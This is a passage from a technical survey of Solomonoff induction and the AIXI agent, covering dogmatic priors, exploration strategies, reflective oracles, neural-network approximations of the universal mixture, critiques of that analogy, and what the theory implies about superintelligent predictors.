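Leike gives a two-action version of the proof. The safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. The exploratory action leads to a series of zero rewards long enough that exploring at step *t* has value at most 1/*t*. Let *w* be the agent's prior weight on this environment, and suppose the agent explores infinitely often.

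Whenever the agent starts to explore at a late step, the true value of its plan is close to zero. Its forecasts are accurate for the actions it takes, so its estimate of that value must also approach zero. But the agent could instead take the safe action forever. The environment is deterministic and fits all the data, so its weight is still at least *w*, and the agent must value the safe plan at *w*/2 or more. If *w* is 1/1,024, that is at least 1/2,048. The estimate for exploring eventually falls below *w*/2. A Bayesian agent would not choose the plan it values less, so it must stop exploring at some point.

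A second environment is identical to the first until the agent stops exploring, after which the exploratory action gives a reward of 1. The agent sees the same percepts in both environments, so it keeps taking the safe action and gets half the reward it could have. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

Lattimore and Hutter also adapt Putnam's construction to agents. If a program computes a deterministic agent's choices, a slightly longer program can give a reward of 0 for whatever the agent chooses and 1 for anything else. So no computable deterministic agent can be even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The argument does not settle whether a program that also flips coins could do better.

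### Priors that freeze the agent

For prediction, changing the reference machine changes the bounds by a constant number of bits. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no comparable protection. They start with an ordinary mixture ξ and any computable policy π, such as "always turn left". They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The new mixture is

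ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. This mixture is still universal, because it includes ξ with a positive weight.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so their relative weights never change. If ε is 0.01, ν always has about 99% of the weight. Departing from π earns no reward under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the agent values it at less than 0.01. It therefore keeps following π as long as it expects π to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic.

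This prior is only slightly worse than the original for prediction. Switching from ξ to ξ′ would add at most eight bits to a forecaster's total loss, but it might keep an agent from ever taking an exploratory action.

Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third bit right, AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior does too, which is worse than random guessing. This cannot happen if the agent maximizes only its next reward. It then abandons π as soon as it is confident that π's next guess is wrong, because it expects almost no reward from following π.

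For any computable policy, there is a prior that makes AIXI perform almost exactly as well as that policy. Some versions of AIXI therefore score near the bottom of Legg and Hutter's intelligence scale when the scale uses a different prior to weight environments. Under some priors, an agent that always does nothing scores close to the maximum.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy. Suppose a rival does better than a policy π in some environment. The two policies must choose different actions after some shared history. A second environment can reproduce that history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the next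 action is π's and 0 forever if it is not, so the rival does worse there. The second environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store a finite history and one action.

The choice of reference machine can also leave AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, with no program to follow. AIXItl considers programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps, each of which proposes actions and estimates the reward. It follows the program with the highest estimate among those that provably never overestimate. Leike constructs a reference machine that also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and would make every program output an impossibly high estimate if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, this never happens. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so no program can be proven never to overestimate.

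Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine. They consider the machines behind their examples unnatural, but point out that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Their result has exceptions. In environments with finitely many states where the agent can always return to any state, a Bayesian agent becomes strongly optimal if it plans further and further ahead as it ages.

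### Exploration and its price

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than is Bayes-optimal. Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) usually follows the Bayes-optimal plan, but explores for a whole planning horizon whenever it expects to learn enough from doing so. Shorter exploration might miss an action that is rewarded only after many repetitions. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal whatever the prior, provided its planning horizon grows more slowly than its age.

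An agent that uses Thompson sampling instead draws one environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. If the drawn environment overestimates the reward, the agent gets less than expected and lowers that environment's weight. The true environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent draws it from time to time, and the resulting rewards count against environments that underestimate them. Leike proved that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best achievable value tends to zero in every environment in the class.

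In the lever example, Thompson sampling has a 10% chance on each draw of selecting the hypothesis that the right lever is better. If the agent draws before every pull, it has a 99% chance of trying the right lever within 44 pulls. From then on, it gets 1 on every pull.

Extra exploration can lose a lot of reward even when no mistake is permanent. Suppose a machine has 1,001 levers, and one is known to give a reward of 0.999. Of the other thousand, one gives 1 and the rest give nothing. Over 1,000 pulls, a Bayesian agent stays with the known lever and loses 1 compared with someone who knows the best lever. Thompson sampling always pulls a lever that might be the best, so it tries about 500 before finding the right one and loses about 500. This is a special case of an example by Leike.

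Lattimore and Hutter showed that if the discount function is computable, no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Randomised agents can avoid this limit. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes one called Inq. With probability 1, Inq's value approaches the best achievable value in every computable probabilistic environment, as long as its planning horizon is bounded. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more from doing so.

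Suppose that the right lever in the earlier example is a trap. Pulling left gives no evidence of this, so Thompson sampling will eventually draw the other hypothesis, pull right, and receive no reward from then on. The Bayesian agent would have kept collecting 0.5 per pull. Thompson sampling still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no agent can get more than 0 once it is in the trap. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged this oddity and thought it unavoidable for learning in environments with irreversible actions.

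Leike avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Under this assumption and some conditions on discounting, the total reward that an asymptotically optimal agent loses compared with the best policy grows more slowly than the number of steps. But the assumption rules out any environment where a mistake could destroy the agent.

An alternative is to force the agent to explore only during an initial training period. A commenter on the forum thread *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* objected that an agent with a good prior would not need this, and that it might not help an agent with a bad one. For example, if the prior assigns high probability to permanent punishment for unusual actions after day 1,000, then 1,000 days of harmless experiments provide no evidence against that prediction.

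One question in the forum discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* was whether to give up asymptotic optimality and aim only for Bayes optimality. The reply was that Bayes optimality does little to determine how much an agent will explore, because almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. A Bayes-optimal agent still faces a trade-off between learning and staying safe, and it may not balance the two well. The suggestion in the reply was "parenting", in which someone helps the agent while it learns.

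### The grain of truth problem

AIXI also has difficulty when it meets another agent like itself, because its hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. Hutter's survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) described AIXI as limit-computable, but Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that it is not. When two actions have the same value, a program's estimates of those values may keep changing order forever, so its choice might never settle. A version that accepts any action whose value is within ε of the best is limit-computable.

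Neither version belongs to the class of environments AIXI considers, so AIXI gives zero weight to the possibility that it is facing its equal. The convergence theorem therefore does not apply. The log-loss bound still holds, but it helps little if every computable model of the opponent predicts badly.

Simpler players have the same problem. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes the other is flipping a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and estimates that bias with Laplace's rule. The best response then depends on which side the opponent has shown more often. But a player who chooses this way isn't flipping such a coin, so each player has ruled out what the other is doing.

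In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied the opposite case, in which each player gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy. They called this condition a "grain of truth". In repeated games where it holds, play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The condition is hard to meet because when players consider more strategies, their best responses also become more complicated and may again fall outside the strategies they consider.

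### Reflective oracles

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed reflective oracles as a solution in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does program T output 1 with probability greater than *p*?" T may flip coins and may itself consult the oracle. The answer must be yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

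The oracle's random answers avoid the problem in Putnam's construction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of the answer. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case where the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that some oracle answers all such questions consistently.

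In matching pennies, each player can ask whether the other will show heads with probability greater than 1/2, then choose the best response. If one player were certain to show heads, the other would choose the best response to heads, and the first would then want to switch to tails. The only consistent outcome is for both to show heads with probability 1/2, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

The hypotheses can now include every program that consults the oracle. A program with the oracle can predict with a mixture over these hypotheses and compare the values of different actions, so a Bayes-optimal agent is one of these programs. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this idea to solve the grain of truth problem in 2016. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Cole Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, extends the approach to every computable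 game in extensive form, which describes a game as a tree of possible moves.

Players who do not know the game also have to explore, and a Bayesian player with a dogmatic prior may fail to do so. The 2016 result therefore used Thompson sampling. Wyeth and colleagues prove that even in an unknown game, some limit-computable strategies converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies.

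These results depend on strong assumptions. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, but no program can determine when their answers have settled. The players must also share the same oracle, which can solve much of their coordination problem in advance. For example, two drivers approaching each other may each ask the oracle whether the other will keep left with probability above 1/2, and keep left if the answer is yes. One oracle makes both keep left, another makes both keep right, and a third makes each choose at random. All three are consistent, so drivers who relied on different oracles could crash.

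### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the environment. It has beliefs about its surroundings, but none about the process that chooses its actions. In 2003, Hutter mentioned that the universal mixture could instead be used to predict the actions as well as the percepts. In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter developed such an agent, called joint AIXI. It predicts the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂... and plans by considering what would follow each action it might take.

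Alexander Meulemans and colleagues take a similar approach in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), where an agent's hypotheses describe entire universes, including the agent itself. They extend reflective oracles to this setting and prove that agents can give positive weight to universes that contain themselves and other agents like them. They also define a "reflective universal inductor", a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can use, and prove that one exists. These constructions are ideal and do not provide a practical algorithm.

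Self-prediction can change what an agent chooses. Suppose two agents play one round of a game in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. One agent believes there is a probability *q* that the other runs the same program and will make the same choice, and that otherwise the other cooperates half the time. Its expected payoff is 3*q* + 1.5(1 − *q*) if it cooperates and *q* + 3(1 − *q*) if it defects, so cooperating is better if *q* is above about 43%.

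AIXI would defect, because it does not treat its own action as evidence about the other machine. Meulemans and colleagues regard the extra cooperation as an advantage of self-prediction. Causal decision theorists would disagree, since choosing to cooperate does not cause the other machine to cooperate.

Self-prediction does not solve the exploration problem. The guarantee for the combined sequence covers only the actions and percepts that occur, so an agent that always pulls the left lever can predict its own behaviour and rewards perfectly and still be mistaken about what would happen if it pulled the right one.

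## 2011–2026: Experiments with computable approximations

In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues described a working agent modelled on AIXI in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. They replaced Solomonoff's sum over programs with a mixture that a computer can calculate exactly, and AIXI's exhaustive planning with a search through randomly sampled futures. The agent learned tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a version of Pac-Man with restricted vision from experience alone. The agent is now mainly of historical interest, but this type of mixture is still useful. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues used one to test neural networks because it gives the best possible forecasts for a known family of sources.

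### Context trees

The mixture comes from an algorithm called context tree weighting, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995. Under each hypothesis, the probability of the next bit depends only on the last few bits. For example, the next bit might be 1 with probability 0.9 after 11, 0.3 after 01 and 0.5 after any 0. Each hypothesis corresponds to a tree whose branches are these contexts (11, 01 and 0 in the example), and smaller trees get larger weights.

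Suppose the trees can use at most one previous bit as context. The mixture starts with half its weight on the tree that ignores context and half on the tree that keeps separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1. Both trees estimate probabilities with a rule close to Laplace's, (*a* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1). After 0101010101, the second tree has assigned the data about 23 times the probability that the first has, so it has 96% of the weight. (The algorithm treats the missing bit before the first as a 0.) The mixture gives a probability of 0.88 that the next bit is 0, while Laplace's rule still gives 1/2.

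With contexts limited to 24 bits, the number of possible trees has about three million digits. The algorithm can still average over all of them because the trees share branches and each new bit affects only 25 nodes. This efficiency depends on restricting the hypotheses to a narrow class. In the sequence 01 001 0001 00001..., every run of zeros is one longer than the last. A short program can count the zeros, but a context tree cannot generalize from one run to a longer one.

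### Language models as compressors

Any forecaster can serve as a data compressor. Arithmetic coding uses its forecasts to encode the data in a file whose length in bits is almost exactly the forecaster's total log loss, and a recipient with the same forecaster can recover the data.

Delétang and colleagues tested language models this way in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2024). Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed image patches to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG. It compressed speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures exclude the size of the model itself, about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

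Neural networks have since become standard in this field. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) reports that they now give the best lossless compression of text, images and driving video. The top entry in the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia under limits on computation, also combines many neural networks to predict one bit at a time. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) cites the prize as its inspiration for using a neural network to approximate the best possible compressor.

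A compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that prints the data. If they total *k* bits on the reference machine, M's log loss on the data is at most *k* bits, so a better compressor lowers the known upper bound on M's loss. Better compression doesn't show that the compressor predicts as M does, since a predictor can do well on Wikipedia by relying on extensive knowledge of English.

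### Training networks on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to approximate M more directly. They generated random programs, ran them, and trained neural networks to predict the outputs, minimizing log loss. An ideal network would make the same predictions as the mixture that generated the data, so if the data came from M, it would predict as M does.

Sampling from M is easier than forecasting with it, because the output of a universal machine fed with coin flips has exactly the distribution M. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the share of samples beginning with x converges to M(x) as the number of samples grows. But they trained each network on about 64 million sequences, and in that many samples a string with probability 2⁻⁴⁰ would appear at the start about 0.00006 times on average. Most strings would not appear at all, so a network has to generalise from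 other strings.

The programs were written in BrainPhoque, a variant of a deliberately minimal programming language. Its seven instructions move a pointer left or right along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the number in the current cell, open or close a loop, and print the number. For example, the program +[.] raises the first cell to 1 and then prints 1s forever. If every instruction is equally likely, a random program begins with these four instructions with probability 7⁻⁴, or one in 2,401.

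To keep the calculation finite, each program ran for at most 1,000 steps, with 200 memory cells, and printed at most 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. When a program stopped printing early, the training ignored the missing symbols, which makes the target the normalised version of the mixture.

The researchers compared five kinds of network, each in three sizes. Four were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a summary forward. One of these was plain, one had a stack as external memory, one had a tape, and the fourth was the LSTM, which is designed to retain information for longer. The fifth kind was the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which can look back directly at earlier symbols. The largest Transformer had only six layers.

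### Matching a known optimum

The cleanest test used sequences from random context trees. Context tree weighting is the exact Bayesian mixture for those sources, so the researchers could calculate the best possible forecasts. They trained networks on such sequences and tested them on 6,000 more.

At the training length of 256 bits, the largest Transformer and the largest LSTM matched the optimal predictor's average log loss almost exactly. On an example sequence, the Transformer's forecasts overlapped the optimal ones. The larger networks performed about equally well at all tree depths. This matters because half of the random trees ignore context and are just biased coins, which could have made the average look better than performance on the other trees. The plain recurrent networks and those with a tape did worst.

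On 1,024-bit sequences, however, the Transformers' forecasts got worse very quickly after step 256, and their errors were often about ten times those of the other networks. LSTMs performed best. Context tree weighting has no such cut-off, because its guarantee applies at every length. So the Transformers had learned to reproduce a Bayesian mixture over the range they were trained on, but not the long-run behaviour that makes Solomonoff's theorem interesting.

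A second test used 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, adding binary numbers and sorting. The networks had to learn all of them at once and identify the current task from the sequence. The largest Transformer was clearly the best at the training length but again failed on longer sequences.

### Results on random programs

Nobody could calculate the ideal forecasts for the BrainPhoque data, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used an upper bound on the log loss of those forecasts. They took the program that generated each sequence, deleted instructions that obviously had no effect, and counted log₂ 7 (about 2.8) bits for each remaining instruction. For the program +[.] the bound is 11.2 bits. Giving each of the 17 possible symbols equal probability would produce a log loss of 1,046 bits over the same 256-symbol sequence.

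All the networks had a lower average loss than the bound, and the larger ones generally did better. Grau-Moya and colleagues call this non-trivial, since the bound uses the actual program, which the networks aren't given. However, beating the bound shows little about how close the networks came to the ideal, because the bound counts one program for each sequence, while the mixture adds up all the programs that print it. For instance, moving the pointer before running +[.] gives the same output, and including just the two programs that do this lowers the 11.2 bits to 10.9. On data drawn from a mixture, no predictor can have a lower expected loss than the mixture itself. The networks therefore fell between the ideal and a bound that the researchers describe as loose, and the experiment doesn't measure how far they were from the ideal.

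They also took the networks trained only on random programs and tested them on the other two kinds of data. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks and LSTMs to the context-tree sequences. On the algorithmic tasks, the networks were only slightly more accurate than a predictor that treats every symbol as equally likely, and almost any training on structured sequences might achieve that. A better test of whether the random programs caused the gain would compare these networks with the same networks trained on an equal amount of simpler synthetic data.

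Random programs are also an inefficient source of interesting data, since only about 0.02% of them produced anything other than a regular pattern. Grau-Moya and colleagues raised the share to 2.5% by learning which instructions tend to follow one another in the interesting programs, although the networks in the published results had not yet trained on the improved samples.

### What the theorems say about the limit of training

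Sampling can favour interesting programs and still keep its connection with M, because the coin flips that define M do not have to be fair. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the outputs still follow a universal mixture if the program's symbols are drawn from any computable probability measure that meets two conditions. Every finite program must have a positive probability, and the probability of a program's first n symbols must shrink to zero as n grows. The proof re-encodes the biased choices as fair coin flips and shows that the mixture belongs to another universal machine, so choosing a sampling method amounts to choosing a reference machine.

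Forecasts can fail when the weights do not meet these conditions. For example, giving each program of *k* bits weight 4⁻ᵏ does not define a measure, because the total weight halves with every extra bit. The resulting forecasts fail even on coin flips, giving the next bit a probability below 1/3 infinitely often.

The paper also shows that a network's forecasts converge to those of the computable mixture if the network can represent the mixture and is trained on unlimited samples by a method that finds that representation. If the limits on program length, running time and sequence length also grow without bound, the forecasts converge to those of normalised M. The paper calls the assumptions about the network "unrealistic" and says the conclusion follows from them tautologically.

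Here too, convergence holds only over an endless series of ever larger networks. Each network is computable, so Putnam's construction gives a sequence that it fails to predict. No program can compute how large the limits must be for a chosen accuracy, because that would make M's forecasts computable. Depth is a more practical obstacle. Imitating a program that runs for 1,000 steps could require a network about 1,000 layers deep, unless the network learns shortcuts. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite evidence that Transformers learn shortcuts for some simple machines, but say they cannot guarantee that their networks share M's universality.

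### Simplicity bias and the case for an analogy

Other researchers have looked for signs of M in networks not trained on random programs. Sterkenburg discusses a leading example, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), by Chris Mingard and colleagues. They set a network's parameters at random, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this to count how often each function appeared. The functions take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output.

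With seven inputs there are 2¹²⁸ such functions. Simple functions turned up far more often than complicated ones, whereas if all were equally likely, a random network would almost never compute one as simple as "always yes". A function's probability roughly followed 2^(−K̃), where K̃ measures how well a standard compression algorithm, Lempel–Ziv, can shorten the function's table of outputs. The result was not sensitive to how the researchers drew the random parameters. Mingard and colleagues note a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction, since all the functions remain possible but simpler ones get exponentially more weight.

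Lempel–Ziv is sometimes a poor stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity because it compresses by finding repeated pieces. A short program can print the first million binary digits of π, but Lempel–Ziv can hardly shorten them. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) raises this objection to language models too. A network may detect statistical regularities and achieve a low log loss without weighting each program by 2 to the power of minus its length.

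The claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction rests mostly on analogy. Young and Witbrock state it in the title of *Transformers as Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2025), and Wan and Mei made a similar claim the same year. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to learn new tasks from a few examples could be a sign of a rough approximation. Genewein and colleagues offer a more careful version in *Algorithmic compression via pretrained neural networks* (2026). As Li and Teng summarise it, pretraining teaches a network to compress sequences by approximating Bayesian prediction over the processes that generated them. Genewein and colleagues stress that extending this account to imperfectly trained networks is an open problem.

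Training to the minimum loss provably yields the mixture behind the training data. For a language model, that data is text and code written mostly by people, so a source's weight depends on how often it contributed to the data, whereas in M the weight depends on program length. The two weightings could be related, but the theorem about training doesn't show that they are. Grau-Moya and colleagues see the data's human origin as an advantage for practical tasks, because random programs have no particular tendency to produce the things people care about.

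### Weighting hypotheses written by a language model

A language model can also supply the hypotheses while a separate formula weights them. In *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, Barber, Young and colleagues (2025) tried this on three small visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few 5-by-5 grids before and after a hidden transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. GPT-4 wrote candidate rules in English, such as "Objects propagate vertically up and down until blocked". The formula weighted each rule by multiplying its accuracy on the examples by a score for brevity.

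For comparison, Barber and colleagues weighted the same rules by how well they fitted the examples, with no preference for short ones. On the first puzzle, with six candidate rules, the brevity method got 16 of the 25 cells right and the alternative got 12. Both solved the second puzzle. The third was the same kind of task as the first but had 20 candidate rules, and the brevity method got 15 cells right and the alternative 16. In total, the brevity method got 56 of 75 cells right and the alternative got 53, a difference far too small to favour either method.

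The brevity method usually expressed less confidence, which Barber and colleagues count as better calibration. On the first puzzle, it avoided the probabilities near 0.9 that the alternative tended to give wrong answers. But this lower confidence doesn't come from Solomonoff's formula. The brevity score falls in a straight line from the shortest rule to the longest, so rules of 20, 25 and 30 tokens score 1, 1/2 and 0 before any adjustment for accuracy. Halving the weight with each extra token would give 1, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A sum over deterministic programs would also exclude a rule that got a single cell wrong, while the brevity method only slightly reduces its weight.

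Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't universal, since it is limited to the rules GPT-4 writes. A correct rule can also get a low weight because it is wordy. In the third puzzle, one candidate got a weight of 0.008, about a tenth of the leader's, although the other method ranked it joint second.

### Sterkenburg's objection

It is questionable whether any of these systems should count as approximations of M, because, as Sterkenburg points out, any computable predictor fits that label given a suitable choice of machine and cut-offs. For example, a universal machine can be built on which Laplace's rule has a one-bit program and every other program starts with a code of at least 1,000 bits. Keeping only programs shorter than 1,000 bits then reduces M to Laplace's rule, which cannot learn the alternating sequence 0101....

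It follows that describing machine learning as progress towards Solomonoff's ideal cannot be wrong, because any method the field builds counts as a step towards it. Sterkenburg makes the same point about simplicity. Any predictor corresponds to some scheme for describing data that gives short descriptions to the sequences to which the predictor assigns high probability, so every predictor favours simplicity in some sense.

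Sterkenburg thinks that M, treated as an ideal to aim at, gives researchers very little guidance. M's distinctive merit is its universal reliability, and every computable approximation loses it completely. The theory also doesn't specify which universal machine to approximate, or which of two approximations is better in the near term. Neth's dilemma about approximations that never converge with one another follows from the same fact. In his view, the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg would prefer researchers to ask which assumptions their methods rely on and which data suit those methods. He considers Mingard and colleagues' finding interesting as a discovery about one particular bias of neural networks, but thinks the comparison with Solomonoff adds nothing.

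### What would give the label content

The experimenters' best reply is that they fixed the machine and the cut-offs before training. Most predictors are not good approximations to the target defined by BrainPhoque with cut-offs of 1,000 steps and 256 symbols, and a network may not be one either. Under Li and Teng's definition, which is suitable here, a predictor approximates a given mixture to within η if its expected log loss, on data drawn from that mixture, is at most η bits higher than the mixture's own. Laplace's rule would fail such a test badly on BrainPhoque data.

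Their theorems also show that an approximation that passes the test adds at most 0.693η to the total squared error, averaged over the sources with the mixture's weights. This average is reassuring only for sources like those in training, because the errors on an individual rare source can be enormous, as their bound mentioned earlier shows. They construct such a case by altering the forecasts only after an opening sequence to which the mixture assigns very low probability. The change hardly affects the average loss, but the forecasts are bad every time for a source that always starts with that sequence.

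The same problem limits what we can infer from a good score on one machine about the score on another. Suppose a predictor is within η = 0.001 bits of the mixture for one machine, and program lengths on a second machine differ by at most *c* bits. Li and Teng's bound gives these limits on the extra squared error, averaged over sources using the second machine's weights.

| Difference in program length, *c* | Extra total squared error, at most |
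|---|---|
| 2 bits | 3.1 |
| 5 bits | 12 |
| 10 bits | 941 |
| 20 bits | about 760 million |

An interpreter for a real programming language takes far more than 20 bits, so the bound is too weak to show that an approximation close to M on one machine is also close on another. When the machine changes, M's own regret changes by only *c* bits, but an approximation's regret can change by more. This supports Sterkenburg's claim that the choice of machine needs its own justification.

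*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proposes learning the machine as well. According to the paper, a network trained as Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest should ideally keep a probability distribution over possible machines and update it with experience. The paper acknowledges that this ideal is as incomputable as Solomonoff induction and that the suggestions it offers may be just as impractical.

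Li and Teng's results give a practical reason to combine random programs with real data. If a tenth of the training data comes from a neglected family of sources, and the network still gets within 0.001 bits of the new mixture, the corresponding limit on extra error for that family is about 2.6, however rare it was before. The theorem holds for a mixture over any countable list of sources, so this reason does not depend on the mixture being universal.

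A decisive measurement looks feasible on a small scale. There are about 16 billion BrainPhoque programs of up to 12 instructions, and a processor that executes a billion instructions a second could run each of them for 1,000 steps in about four and a half hours. These runs would give the exact forecasts of a bounded mixture. A network trained on samples from the mixture could then be compared with those forecasts to calculate its excess log loss, instead of being compared with a loose bound.

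The test should also report results for the longest programs separately. A particular 12-instruction program has a probability of about one in 14 billion, so a network trained on 64 million samples would almost certainly never have seen it. If the network's forecasts matched the mixture on such programs, it would have learned more than the common patterns. Checking sequences on which rival mixtures disagree, such as the growing runs of zeros that a context tree predicts poorly, would be just as important. Calling the network an approximation of Solomonoff induction would add nothing unless its forecasts on those sequences were closer to the BrainPhoque mixture than to a context-tree mixture.

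## 2015–2026: Conclusions drawn about superintelligent agents

Writers on superintelligence usually argue from M and AIXI themselves rather than from the approximations that people can run. Arbital's *AIXI*, a reference page that Yudkowsky wrote around 2015, credits Solomonoff induction with vastly superintelligent skill at prediction. It adds that AIXI could, roughly speaking, solve every ordinary problem that a human or an intergalactic civilisation could solve, and that it "could tear apart a god like tinfoil". The page also calls AIXI unrealistic and compares it to the perfectly round ball in a physics exercise, which students have to understand before they can deal with real balls.

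The Arbital dialogue explains why an impossible method might be worth knowing. In the 1830s, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited power could play perfectly by checking every possible continuation. No machine beat the world champion until 1997, but Shannon already understood the problem in a way Poe had not. The dialogue argues that Solomonoff did for reasoning about the world what Shannon did for chess. Theorems establish that his method would outpredict the mathematician Terence Tao, since the mixture contains an exact copy of him.

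Later in the dialogue, the sceptical character objects that something can contain a good reasoner without explaining how good reasoning works. For example, natural selection produced human beings, but population genetics does not explain how intelligence works. The defender of Solomonoff induction accepts this.

### A scale with AIXI at the top

The measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 gives an agent π the score

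Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) over all computable environments μ

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent scores well if it gets high rewards in many environments, and simple environments count for more. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, calls AIXI, which has the top score by definition, a theoretical model of a superintelligent agent and describes universal agents as an upper bound on the performance of general-purpose computable ones.

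*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, places future machines on this scale. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as roughly matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. AIXI is the upper end of the scale, which improving ASIs could approach but never reach.

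AIXI's top score is limited evidence of how well it would do in any one environment, including the world people live in. Suppose a rival gets 0.5 more reward than AIXI in an environment with a 20-bit description. The score weights that environment by 2⁻²⁰, so AIXI's lead shrinks by only about five ten-millionths. AIXI stays on top if its weighted lead across all the other environments combined is larger than that. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the lead it needs is negligible.

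Genewein and colleagues expect a specialised algorithm to outperform AIXI on some benchmarks, and AIXI to overtake it as the set of tasks becomes broad enough. They use the score informally, to give meaning to the idea of a continuum. The objection does not undermine that use, but the score does not show that AIXI would do best in our own world.

### Real machines are on the losing side of the inequality

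It is tempting to reason that M outpredicts every human, that a superintelligence would resemble M, and that a superintelligence would therefore outpredict every human. But a superintelligence running on a computer is a program, so it is one of the predictors that M dominates. If A is such a machine and H is a human whose forecasts a program could imitate, the theorem gives

M's loss ≤ A's loss + K(A) and M's loss ≤ H's loss + K(H).

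Neither inequality compares A with H. If M loses 1,000 bits on some data, A might lose 2,000 and H 500,000, or the other way round. For any A, Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence that A never learns.

A real machine can still obtain a guarantee relative to particular people. If it gives half its weight to Tao's forecasts and half to its own, its total log loss will never exceed his by more than one bit. M has such a guarantee relative to everyone, because its mixture already includes every program that imitates a person. A real machine has to either find and run a program that imitates Tao or get the forecasts from Tao himself.

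### A gigabyte of knowledge

Even for M, the guarantee can be weak if the rival program contains a lot of information. If a diagnostic program contains a gigabyte of medical knowledge and no shorter program makes the same forecasts, M's total log loss may exceed the program's by 8 billion bits. If the program gives each correct yes-or-no diagnosis a probability of 0.99 and M gives it 1/2, M falls behind by 0.985 bits each time. The theorem therefore permits about 8.1 billion such diagnoses, or roughly one for every person alive.

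M would fall that far behind on some data. If the sequence is a gigabyte of patternless digits, someone with a copy of the file predicts every digit and loses nothing, while M learns each digit only by seeing it and loses about 8 billion bits in total.

The time M takes to receive 8 billion bits depends on the data source. The visual rates below come from the Arbital dialogue, and the reading rate is based on 250 words a minute.

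| Data | Bits per second | Time to receive 8 billion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw webcam video | 4 billion | 2 seconds |
| Signals leaving the retina | 100 million | 80 seconds |
| Vision after early processing | 1 million | 2.2 hours |
| Text at reading speed | 200 | 463 days |
| One yes-or-no result a day | 0.00001 | 22 million years |

The constant limits M's total shortfall but not how long that shortfall takes to build up, so M may not have caught up with the rival by these times. A rival whose advantage is only 0.01 bits per symbol could stay ahead for 800 billion symbols. Video is also repetitive, so most of its bits improve M's predictions very little.

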